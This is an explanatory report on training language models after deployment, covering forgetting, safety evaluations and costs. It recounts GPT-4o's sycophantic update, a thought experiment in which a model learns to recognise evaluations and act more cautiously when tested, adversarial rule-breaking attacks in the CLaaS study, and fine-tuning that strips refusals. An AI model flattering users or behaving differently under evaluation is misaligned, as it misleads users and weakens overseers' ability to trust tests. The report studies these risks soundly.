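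Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May (Chowdhry, 2026, in *Cursor*). Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes the training at some length, including the use of 25 times as many artificial tasks as for Composer 2, but doesn't mention live training. Cursor may have stopped live training, or the announcement may only cover how it built the model before release.

Cursor's data now also feed into the slower, ordinary training cycle. Cursor says it trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including interactions between programmers and agents. Lessons from Cursor's users can therefore reach people who use Grok for other work.

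### When users preferred a worse model

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI considered this a safety problem, partly because many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Others were meant to make better use of memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably added to the problem because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

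This is good evidence that user feedback can pull a model in the wrong direction, but not that the ratings alone caused the problem. OpenAI's explanation was an early assessment, and the company did not publish an experiment that removed only the ratings. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, more simply attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

The ordinary safeguards were all in place, but they didn't stop the release of a sycophantic model. The automated tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive numbers and released it. The A/B test couldn't have helped much, because it relied on the same kind of approval that had probably distorted the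 training.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and had recognised the problem by Sunday. Its quickest remedy was to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives in its context. It made this change late on Sunday night, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version's weights, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI put GPT-4o through a normal release instead of training it live, and had a known earlier version to return to. A company that released a new checkpoint every five hours and took two days to notice the same problem could have released nine more by then, each trained partly on people's reactions to a sycophantic model.

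OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would block a release over behaviour problems, even if A/B results were good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release.

### Prototypes that learn from deployment

In 2026, researchers published several systems meant to update a model's weights from its use without the hundreds of millions of daily requests that Cursor gets. All of these systems used fairly small models.

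In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft have a model write notes on its experience, then train it to behave as if it had read them. They had models play two simple games without being told the rules. In Frozen Lake, a player crosses a small grid without falling into holes. In Sokoban, a player pushes a box to a target. The game only describes what happened after each move, and the model writes notes on the general lessons from a batch of games.

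To move those lessons into the weights, the researchers use two copies of the model. The "teacher" has the lessons in its context and keeps its weights fixed. The "student" doesn't see the lessons. It writes a reply, and training brings its predictions closer to the teacher's at every word:

L(θ) = average over t of D<sub>KL</sub>( π<sub>θ</sub>(· | x, y<sub>&lt;t</sub>) ‖ π<sub>teacher</sub>(· | e, x, y<sub>&lt;t</sub>) )

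Here x is the game so far, e is the set of lessons, and y<sub>&lt;t</sub> is the part of the student's reply before word t. D<sub>KL</sub> measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and equals zero when they match. The developer then deploys the student, collects new games and repeats the process. The developer needs only transcripts from users, not numerical scores or access to their machines.

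The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, won 7.3% of Frozen Lake games at first. It won 23.8% with the lessons in its context and 31.1% after training, without them in context. For a slightly larger model playing Sokoban, the corresponding rates were 7.5%, 18.2% and 21.4%. Training on lessons drawn from raw transcripts was far more effective than training on the transcripts themselves, which left the Sokoban rate at 7.8%.

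These games are very different from real deployment. The Frozen Lake grid had only nine squares, including the start and the goal. If those two stay in fixed corners, the two holes can be placed in only 21 ways, so the 128 test maps were very unlikely to be new to the model. The result shows that training can move notes into the weights, but it doesn't show much about how well a model would handle unfamiliar work.

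Cursor used a related technique to train Composer 2.5. When the model tried to use a tool that didn't exist, for example, Cursor inserted a reminder of the available tools at that point and trained the model to act as it would with the reminder, even when the reminder was absent. Cursor describes this as part of the training before release.

Real users rarely repeat a request so that the model can try again. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed around this limitation. The system stores each conversation temporarily and trains on it several times while the model keeps serving users. Training changes only an adapter, a small set of added weights, and the server loads the updated adapter without restarting.

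The researchers tested the system on Qwen3-8B, with one chip serving the model and another training it. Operators had given the model complicated rules, and a second AI model, playing the user, tried to talk it into breaking them. The second model changed its attacks as the first improved. The 100 scenarios arrived in five groups of 20.

| Method | Success on later, unseen groups | Success on all groups at the end |
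|---|---|---|
| No learning | not reported | 27.2% |
| Earlier examples in the context | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| Weight updates, PPO | 37.6% | 49.0% |
| Weight updates, REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 43.9% |
| Weight updates, self-distillation | 61.2% | 75.2% |

The three kinds of weight update differ in how they turn a result into a training signal. Self-distillation, like the method in the game experiments, can learn from written feedback as well as from a score. The 61.2% is better evidence than the 75.2% of what the model learned about new attacks, because the 75.2% includes scenarios it had trained on. The 61.2% is still more than twice the rate with examples in the context.

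Reusing old conversations has a limit, because each update makes the model differ more from the version that produced them. With REINFORCE++, Fallah and colleagues got the best results by keeping each conversation for up to 25 updates, and training became unstable when they kept conversations longer. Their experiment also had an automatic check of whether the model had followed the rules, which most conversations at work lack.

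Weight updates won't always beat notes by this much. In the earlier experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues, updating the weights improved on good records in the model's context by only 2.2 percentage points. Notes seem to work well when the lesson is a fact or procedure the model can look up. Resisting manipulation is more like a habit, and a list of past examples apparently didn't teach it.

### Which corrections belong in the weights?

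A correction that is right for one user can be wrong for everyone else. Monday's remark about pnpm, for example, should not change what the assistant does in other people's projects.

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes SLIFT, a system meant to make this distinction automatically. SLIFT splits each piece of feedback into separate points and classifies each one by how it relates to the original request. A correction of a factual error applies to any good answer, so SLIFT uses it to train an adapter that sets the model's default behaviour. A kitchen analogy is only one way to give a good answer, so a request for one goes to a second adapter, which learns when such a refinement would help. SLIFT does not learn from a change of subject, such as a request for a poem.

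On MemoryBench, a test with simulated users, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.17 to 55.85. Four systems that stored experience in external memory scored lower than the unchanged model, so poorly chosen memories can make a model perform worse than it would with none. SLIFT raised Ministral3-14B's average less, from 49.81 to 53.22.

Real feedback was much less helpful. Li and colleagues had another AI model judge whether feedback was relevant, identified a problem, and was specific enough to act on. It met all three criteria in 97.0% of the simulated tasks but only 50.4% of those from real conversations. When they trained Ministral on the real feedback, the share of its answers that an AI judge preferred to the originals rose by only about one percentage point, though its score on a standard test of following instructions rose by 3.8 points.

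The other prototypes learned from simulated users or automatic checkers, which give clearer feedback than most people do. Their results therefore probably overstate how much a deployed model could learn from the same number of conversations.

### When a safety evaluation expires

A safety report describes only the version that the evaluators tested, so the more often a developer updates the model, the faster the report goes out of date. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that frequent updates undermine audits, safety documents and pre-release tests. Updates also make it harder to work out whether the original training or later learning caused an accident.

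Some of the possible changes would be unintended. A coding assistant that learns from security researchers, for example, could become better at attacking software. New training could also weaken the model's safety training, which is stored in the same weights as everything else. More awkwardly, the model could learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions used in evaluations and behave more cautiously when it sees them.

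These examples are hypothetical, but Composer's clarifying questions were a real, though harmless, case of gradual drift. The GPT-4o update shows that the problem can also arise without live learning. An evaluation can become outdated whenever a developer changes a model's weights but keeps its name.

Testing every new version, as Cursor does, catches sudden failures in whatever the tests measure, but it could miss a slow decline if developers compare each version only with the one before. For example, suppose a model's refusal rate for dangerous requests falls by half a percentage point with each update, which is too little for the test to detect. After 40 updates, or just over eight days on a five-hour cycle, the rate would have fallen by 20 points. Comparing each version with the last one that had a full evaluation would avoid this problem.

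Testing also takes time. Automated tests fit into a five-hour cycle, but experts probing whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon can't start again several times a day. A model that is tested constantly may also train on the test conversations and learn to pass. Developers can keep their own tests out of the training data, but they may not recognise an outside evaluator who uses an ordinary account.

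A drift limit would allow small updates and require a new evaluation once the model had moved too far from the version evaluators tested. Li and colleagues use a similar penalty during training, which grows as the model's predictions move away from those of the original. But there is no agreed measure of how much drift is safe. A model's behavior could change greatly on a few dangerous requests but hardly at all on ordinary ones, so an average over all requests would barely show the change.

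The Oxford paper also suggests separating the parts of a model that learn from the parts responsible for safe behaviour. Adapters leave the original weights untouched, so what the model has learned is easy to remove. But an active adapter can change how the whole model behaves, so using one doesn't guarantee safety. Researchers might one day be able to check directly whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals have survived an update, but they don't yet have reliable tools for this.

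Logs of each update would help investigators find out when a problem began and which data caused it. If somebody notices the problem and knows which checkpoint was the last good one, rolling back to it limits the damage, though neither logging nor rollback prevents the first harmful answer.

Together, these measures seem adequate for a coding assistant whose users can see most of its failures. They are much weaker against rare, severe dangers, where the tests are slow and users may not complain. A developer could reasonably let such a model learn in small steps between full evaluations, as long as it doesn't put off the next one indefinitely.

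### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers systems that keep learning, since its definition of an AI system includes those that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Its specific rules for such learning apply to high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit.

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. It needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which means an unplanned change that affects its compliance, or a change to its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes that result from later learning do not count as substantial modifications if the provider defined them in advance and included them in the documents for the original assessment. Medical device regulators use a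 similar approach.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and retrains it every month. If its original documents describe the retraining and the resulting changes in performance, the company can keep retraining without a new assessment. If the software starts to do something outside that plan and no longer meets the requirements, the company needs a new assessment. In effect, the law limits how far the software can drift, and the company proposes the limit. This suits a system with one narrow task better than a general chatbot, because nobody can list in advance everything a chatbot might learn from its users.

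Article 15 requires providers to eliminate the risk of feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible. In a feedback loop, a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. For example, if recruiters mostly interview applicants the software ranks highly, later training may reinforce those rankings. Other articles require high-risk systems to keep automatic logs and providers to monitor performance after release.

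An ordinary coding assistant or chatbot usually falls outside the high-risk category, so these rules wouldn't normally cover a loop like Cursor's. The Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to keep their technical documentation up to date. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them and reduce the dangers, but the Act doesn't say how many updates a developer may make before repeating an evaluation.

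## Why new learning erases old learning, and what limits the damage

Training a model on something new can damage abilities it already had, even if nothing in the new data contradicts them. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because a network uses the same weights for many tasks, while ordinary training only corrects errors on the new examples.

### Forgetting with two weights

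A model with two inputs and two weights is enough to show the problem:

output = w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub>

Task A is to output 2 when the input is (1, 1), and the weights (1, 1) do this correctly. Task B is to output 3 when the input is (1, 0), but with these weights the output is 1. Changing w<sub>2</sub> makes no difference to B because its second input is zero, so training raises w<sub>1</sub> to 3 and leaves w<sub>2</sub> at 1. The model now gets B right, but its output for A is 3 + 1 = 4.

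The weights (3, −1) solve both tasks, giving 3 for B and 3 − 1 = 2 for A. Training on B alone stops at (3, 1), because the error on B is already zero there and the training data has no examples of A that would produce an error.

Replay means mixing examples of the old task into the new training. The total squared error is then:

(w<sub>1</sub> − 3)² + (w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> − 2)²

This is zero only at (3, −1), so training ends up there. As w<sub>1</sub> rises to fit B, the output for A becomes too high, which pushes both weights down. B's example pulls w<sub>1</sub> back up, but w<sub>2</sub> keeps falling to −1.

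A developer without A's data might instead penalise each weight for moving away from its old value:

(w<sub>1</sub> − 3)² + λ[(w<sub>1</sub> − 1)² + (w<sub>2</sub> − 1)²]

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Task B doesn't depend on w<sub>2</sub>, so w<sub>2</sub> stays at 1, while w<sub>1</sub> settles at (3 + λ)/(1 + λ). If λ is 1, then w<sub>1</sub> is 2. The output for B is 2 when it should be 3, and the output for A is 3 when it should be 2. Changing λ improves one task and worsens the other, and no value of λ leads to (3, −1). Task A depends only on the sum of the two weights, so raising one is harmless if the other falls by the same amount, but the penalty applies to each weight separately and so discourages both changes.

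*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) sorts the remedies for forgetting into replay, penalties for changing important weights, and added capacity for new tasks. Some newer methods instead change the training data so that the model's behaviour shifts less.

### Replay without the old data

Replay is the most direct remedy, but developers often can't use the original data. Anyone who adapts a downloaded model, for example, usually doesn't have its training data. Language models can write text that resembles their own training data, so developers can replay that text instead.

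In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) first trained a tiny model on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding while keeping only the last three digits. With ordinary training, accuracy on each earlier task collapsed. The researchers then froze a copy of the model before each new task and used the copy to generate practice examples of the earlier tasks. Adding these examples to the training data eliminated the forgetting.

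They also taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. To get replay text, they gave the model only the marker that opens a text and let it continue. It produced passages resembling research abstracts, essays and program code. The training then minimised:

L<sub>total</sub> = L<sub>new</sub> + λL<sub>replay</sub>

L<sub>new</sub> is the error on Verilog, and L<sub>replay</sub> measures how far the model's predictions on the replay text have moved from the original model's. This method almost entirely prevented drops in scores on three tests of science and general knowledge.

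How a developer uses replay text also matters. Penalising changes in the model's predictions worked equally well on public text from a different model's training data. But when Marek and colleagues instead trained the model to predict that text, it forgot more than with no replay, perhaps because it now had two unfamiliar kinds of data to learn.

Replay can't help much if the network has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits of information per weight. They trained a model with 6 million weights on about 17,000 tokens per weight, and even with replay it could not get better at Spanish without getting worse at English, though a model trained on 20 tokens per weight could. Developers train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per weight because small models are cheaper to run. These small models may therefore be the hardest to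 update, although the models in this experiment were far smaller than any in practical use.

Much of the damage may also sit in one part of the network. A language model has a row of weights for each token it can output. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) found that, in models with up to 1.4 billion weights, forgetting was concentrated in the rows for tokens that rarely appeared in the new data. Their one-line change to the optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes, removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting in the seven settings where training was stable, without using old data. Combining the change with replay removed 79.8% when they trained a Qwen model on Korean. Repairing the rows afterwards recovered less than 5% of the loss, so a developer has to use the method during training. The method should help most where the new data use a narrow vocabulary.

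### Penalties on important weights

The best-known penalty is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017. It makes a weight harder to move if the old task depends on it more:

L(θ) = L<sub>B</sub>(θ) + (λ/2) Σ<sub>i</sub> F<sub>i</sub>(θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>A,i</sub>)²

L<sub>B</sub> is the error on the new task, and θ<sub>A,i</sub> is the value of weight i after training on the old task. F<sub>i</sub>, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the model's predictions on the old task are to that weight. Weights with a low F<sub>i</sub> can change freely. This is a clear improvement on penalising all weights equally. The method needs the old data only once, to calculate the F<sub>i</sub> values.

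It doesn't solve the two-weight example. Task A is equally sensitive to both weights, so F<sub>1</sub> and F<sub>2</sub> are equal and the result is the same compromise as before. A fuller version would also record how pairs of weights affect the task together. Its penalty here would be proportional to (Δw<sub>1</sub> + Δw<sub>2</sub>)², where Δ means the change in a weight. That penalty is zero at (3, −1), so it would find the right answer. But for a model with a billion weights, the full table of these pairwise effects would have about a billion billion entries, which is far too many to store.

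### Adapters and memory slots

An adapter leaves the old weights unchanged and stores what the model newly learns separately. In the two-weight example, the developer could keep (1, 1) and save a change of (+2, 0) for task B. The model then gets B right with the adapter on and A right with it off. Nothing is lost, but the system has to identify which task it has been given, because the output for A is still 4 when the adapter is on.

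A model can therefore still forget when its adapter stays on all the time. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 205 million weights on general web text, then on mathematics. LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, learned less mathematics than full fine-tuning and also forgot more. They used the same low learning rate for every method, which may have put LoRA at a disadvantage, since adapters often need a higher one. Han and colleagues found that forgetting rose 23-fold when LoRA training could also change the model's output layer, though their change to the optimiser prevented this.

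Separate adapters suit lessons that belong to one customer or project, such as the correction about pnpm. An adapter that keeps learning can overwrite its earlier lessons, and merging several adapters into one can bring back some of the interference.

Another way to keep lessons apart is to give the network many memory slots, only a few of which are active for any one input. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues proposed this in 2025 and called it sparse memory fine-tuning. Training on a new fact changes only the slots the fact uses, so it should leave most other knowledge intact. However, the method requires a model built with such slots, and most models don't have them. It also seems better suited to separate facts than to a general habit, such as checking a file before editing it, which probably can't be confined to a few slots.

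### Staying close to the old model

Reinforcement learning usually causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce supplied answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, used each method to train dozens of versions of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. The versions trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier abilities as they improved on the new tasks. Those trained by supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores but lost much more of their earlier abilities, especially when trained on mathematics, where even small gains came with substantial forgetting.

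The amount of forgetting depended closely on how far training had moved the model's behaviour on the new task:

distance = average over x of D<sub>KL</sub>( π<sub>0</sub>(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) )

Here x is a prompt from the new task, π<sub>0</sub> is the model before training, and π is the model afterwards. A curve based on this distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in the language models. A developer can measure the distance during training without any of the old data. Shenfeld and colleagues found this relationship empirically and don't fully know why it holds.

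Reinforcement learning keeps the model close to its original behaviour because it is on-policy, meaning the model learns from its own answers. Training therefore mostly makes some of its existing behaviour more common. Supervised fine-tuning can pull the model towards answers it would almost never have written, even if it already had a good way of solving the problem.

In the image experiment, a network had to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even number counted as a correct answer for an even digit. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct answers were closest to the network's existing behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. A developer could therefore limit forgetting with well-chosen supervised data, though the ideal answers are harder to calculate for a chatbot. Cursor's loop and the self-distillation prototypes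 also train on the current model's own outputs, which should give them some of the same protection.

On-policy training may fail on a difficult new task, because a model can't learn to repeat a success it has never had.

### Learning at different speeds

Researchers at Google have tried to reduce forgetting by building networks whose parts learn at different speeds. In their design, called Nested Learning, information passes through a chain of blocks. The fastest block updates its weights after each short stretch of text, and the slowest updates rarely. New information first changes the fast blocks and gradually influences the slower ones. But *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), written partly by the same researchers, acknowledges that this design only postpones forgetting, because the network's capacity stays the same.

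Their newer design adds periods of "sleep", when the model takes in no new data and moves recent lessons into slower blocks:

1. The model calculates the next update to a fast block, but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It activates a small set of new weights in the next slower block.
3. It trains only those new weights, so that its predictions after the update will match its predictions before it.
4. It applies the update, and clears the extra weights that earlier sleeps had added to the fast block so that it can use them again.

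The model then "dreams" by writing its own practice material about what it has recently learned. Separate copies of the model train on different samples of this material, and the system rewards the samples that improve a copy's results. Google Research's *The sleep framework* (27 October 2026) presents the method as a way for models to keep learning new facts after deployment.

In one test, a model trained on 200 passages and then answered questions about them without seeing the text. It answered 31.9% of the questions correctly before training and 32.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. SEAL, an earlier method in which a model writes its own training data, reached 43.2%, and sleep reached 46.2%. Without the practice material from dreaming, sleep reached only 36.2%, so most of the improvement came from that material. Adding new weights made only a small difference in mathematics. On the 2024 AIME,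 a difficult school competition, Qwen3-8B scored 73.8% before training, 79.2% with the full method and 78.2% without the extra weights.

These tests mainly measure how well the model learns. The best evidence that it remembers comes from an experiment in which a model studied two languages it had never seen, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A standard model lost most of what it had gained. A version with three stages of consolidation translated almost as well as when it had studied each language alone. Learning two languages is a much smaller test than years of daily updates, during which the model would need more and more spare capacity.

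*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) describes Fast-Slow Training, which divides learning between a model's weights and its prompts. The method keeps several prompts for each task. Every six training steps, a separate model reads recent attempts and the feedback on them, then revises the prompts. Reinforcement learning updates the weights while the model being trained uses these prompts. Advice that applies only to the current task can go into a prompt, so the weights don't have to change as much.

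With Qwen3-8B, Fast-Slow Training matched the best result of ordinary reinforcement learning in a third of the training steps on two tasks, predicting a program's output and checking factual claims. In mathematics it needed about 70% of the steps. When the two methods performed equally well, Fast-Slow Training had changed the model up to 70% less, measured by KL divergence (D<sub>KL</sub>) from the original.

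Prompts also helped with tasks that the model could hardly do. In a puzzle about finding a path between two points, ordinary reinforcement learning made almost no progress for about 250 steps. With prompts that explained where earlier attempts had gone wrong, the model began to succeed after about 50 steps.

The drawback is that some of the learning is in the prompts, so the weights may be much less useful without them. In fact-checking, the trained weights and revised prompts together achieved 21.2%, compared with 11.6% for the weights alone and 10.6% for the prompts alone. In mathematics, nearly all the improvement was in the weights.

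### Eight methods on the same tests

Most of these experiments compare a new method with a few rivals on tests its inventors chose. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a comparison from July, is more useful for choosing between methods because it puts eight of them through the same sequences. All eight start from Qwen3-8B, and they fall into four groups:

- **Prompts.** GEPA repeatedly revises a single prompt, and ACE edits a playbook of lessons. Neither changes the weights.
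- **Supervised training.** SFT is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. SDFT also pulls the model towards its own previous version.
- **Reinforcement learning.** GRPO rewards answers that do better than the model's other attempts at the same question. SDPO trains on pairs of the model's own better and worse answers.
- **Context compression.** Cartridges squeezes the training material into a small trained component that the system loads before each question. In-place TTT adjusts some weights while reading each input, then resets them.

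In the first test, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, then to answer biology questions, with 500 examples of each. GEPA improved by almost 40% on finance but lost nearly all of that gain after training on biology. SDFT was the only method to finish at or above its starting score on all three subjects.

A test of changing facts better reflects what a deployed assistant needs to do. The researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026, trained the model on facts that had changed, and tested it on both those and unchanged facts. GRPO came closest to learning the new facts without losing the unchanged ones. GEPA learned the most new facts, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15.

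That damage to unchanged facts may not be real, however. Many Wikipedia edits only change the formatting, and the scoring gave no credit for partly correct answers. When the researchers removed dubious edits and gave partial credit, SDFT's losses disappeared, but it still hadn't learned the new facts. Only GRPO and SDPO visibly improved, each scoring about 0.22 in the final month, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. The evidence that reinforcement learning can update facts therefore holds up better after these corrections than the evidence that other methods corrupt old ones.

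In the third test, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. GRPO got worse, probably because share prices are so unpredictable that it was often rewarded for lucky guesses. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, but each year had only 50 test reports. If the final figure came from a single remaining year, its margin of error was around 13 percentage points, so it is only weak evidence of a real improvement.

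| Method | Three unrelated subjects | Changed facts | Share prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Learned quickly, then lost much of it | Largest gains in the original test, with losses on unchanged facts | Got worse on future years |
| Supervised training | SDFT kept or improved all three | SDFT learned little and did no harm in the corrected test | SDFT improved on future years; SFT stayed near chance |
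| Reinforcement learning | SDPO kept gains in finance and biology | GRPO and SDPO learned some new facts | GRPO got worse; SDPO held up on future years |
| Context compression | Mostly flat or worse | Close to the untrained model | Cartridges was stable; In-place TTT learned nothing |

In the last test, agents carried out chains of tasks in an email program, where each task depended on the one before. A playbook raised a larger Qwen model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Qwen3-8B completed no three-step chains at first, but completed 40.0% after supervised training on a stronger agent's successful attempts. This shows that the model can learn from another agent's experience more than from its own. It still completed only 6.7% of ten-step chains.

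The researchers conclude that prompts alone are not enough in most of these situations. This seems right for the prompt methods they tested, which keep editing a single prompt or playbook. But a system that stores separate notes and retrieves the relevant ones wouldn't have to overwrite its finance advice to learn biology. The ranking of the supervised and reinforcement learning methods is also tentative, because the researchers trained each for only about 16 steps per stage and did not use the same learning rate for all of them.

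### When a network stops being able to learn

Loss of plasticity means that a network becomes worse at learning anything new. It is a separate problem from forgetting, since a network could keep every old ability and still be unable to learn a new one.

In simple networks, one cause is that some units (the small calculations that make up a network) end up giving zero for every input. Training then has no way to tell which direction to move their weights. Reinforcement learning can get stuck in a similar way. GRPO and related methods score each attempt at a problem against the others:

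A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − r̄) / (σ + ε)

Here r<sub>i</sub> is the attempt's reward, r̄ is the average reward, σ is the spread of the rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every A<sub>i</sub> is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Earlier training can make a model's answers less varied, which lowers the chance that at least one will succeed.

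Tiwari and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with ordinary reinforcement learning, then tried to teach it to check factual claims. Its accuracy on the new task fell to about zero within 40 steps and stayed there for the rest of the 400-step run. A model that had learned mathematics through Fast-Slow Training learned the new task almost as well as one with no earlier training. The problem was much milder when physics came first. After 400 steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning reached 19.9%, compared with 24.2% for the one trained with Fast-Slow Training.

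In another experiment, the task changed every 200 steps within a single run. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned the first task, fact-checking, but then improved by only 2.6 percentage points on predicting program outputs. With Fast-Slow Training, it improved by 21.3 points. Keeping the weights closer to the original model therefore seems to preserve its ability to learn as well as its existing skills.

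Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backpropagation. He also thinks the field has made continual learning sound more exotic than it is. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations.

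Sutton and several colleagues described that algorithm in a 2024 paper in *Nature*, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. It trains a network in the usual way but keeps replacing a few of the least useful units with new, random ones. This directly addresses the problem of units that have stopped learning, and it does little harm because the network barely used the units it replaces.

Replacing unused units seems less likely to cure forgetting. In the two-weight example, task A uses both weights, so there is no spare weight to replace, and training on B would still ruin A. Sutton may have more in mind than this one algorithm. Even so, the claim that the world is too big for any agent seems to count against a total cure, because an agent with limited capacity would eventually have to discard something. Marek and colleagues' overfilled model had this problem. A more defensible version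 of Sutton's claim is that a well-designed agent could choose to forget what it no longer needs.

### What further training does to refusals

A model learns through training to refuse dangerous requests, so later training can weaken its refusals just as it can weaken its Spanish. Marek and colleagues note that fine-tuning can also damage safety behaviour. The new data don't have to be harmful, since task B in the two-weight example contains nothing that opposes task A.

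In the best-known demonstration, from 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, after which it complied with most of the dangerous requests they tried. Fine-tuning it on harmless data also weakened its refusals, though by less. Current models may be more or less fragile, so the experiment is better evidence that the problem exists than of how serious it is today.

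The remedies for forgetting might help preserve refusals, but the main experiments on them didn't measure this. Marek and colleagues tested whether their chat model still knew science and general facts. Their replay text resembled web pages and program code, which rarely show an assistant turning down a request, so it may have done little to protect refusals. The six standard tests that Shenfeld and colleagues ran on their language models covered truthfulness and following instructions, but not dangerous requests. A model could do well on all these tests and still have become easier to misuse.

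Replay protects only what its examples cover, so a developer should include dangerous requests along with the original model's refusals. The developer can easily collect these refusals by giving the requests to a frozen copy of the model before the update. The developer should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, or the updated model may start refusing those too.

A model can lose its refusals through forgetting, or because a reward based on users' satisfaction trains them away, as in the Oxford thought experiment. Replay would counteract this change, but the reward would keep reinforcing it until the developer fixed the reward.

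## What training, retraining and updating cost

A developer can train a lesson into a model's weights, which costs money once, or put it in the model's context, which adds a little to the cost of every request. Which is cheaper depends mainly on how much training the lesson needs and how often people use the model. Testing the changed model can cost more than changing it.

### From weights and tokens to dollars

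Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations for each weight and each token of training data. EleutherAI, a research group that trains open models, writes this as:

C ≈ 6PD

Here C is the number of operations, P is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens.

Two of the six operations happen in the forward pass, when the model makes a prediction. It multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running total. The other four happen in the backward pass, which works out how to reduce the error. For each weight, the backward pass calculates how a change in the weight would affect the error and how a change in the weight's input would affect it. Each calculation takes one multiplication and one addition. The second is needed to adjust the weights in the previous layer, which produced that input. Epoch AI points out that the first layer has no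 previous layer, so its backward pass takes only as many operations as its forward pass.

The rule is approximate. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them during the backward pass, which raises the 6 towards 8, according to *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026). Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and for these models P counts only the weights used per token.

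The same guide gives the example of a model with 70 billion weights and 2 trillion training tokens:

6 × (7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 8.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into dollars with this equation:

cost = C / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

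Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pretraining, the long first stage that produces a base model. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. At 35% utilisation, the example run needs about 674,000 chip-hours. An index of actual rentals put the H100 at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, the run would cost about $1.8 million, or $4.3 million at 15% utilisation. The median advertised price was $3.53 an hour, which would add 29% to either figure.

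Newer chips don't automatically make training cheaper. Nvidia's B200 has a little over twice the H100's peak speed at the same numerical precision. But it rented for $9.52 an hour in late November (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026), about three and a half times the H100's October price.

### The price of a new frontier model

The final training run for a leading model in 2025 cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI estimates that xAI, now SpaceXAI, used 246 million H100-hours to train Grok 4, at a cost of about $490 million. Epoch reached the same total using rental prices and using the cost of owning and powering the chips, but both calculations rely on a count of chip-hours that comes largely from xAI's vague public statements. Epoch assumed a rental price of around $2 per chip-hour. At the October 2026 price of $2.74, the same run would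 cost about $670 million.

Estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 vary more. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses a figure of around $200 million for pretraining, but a footnote puts the model's cost only slightly below Grok 4's.

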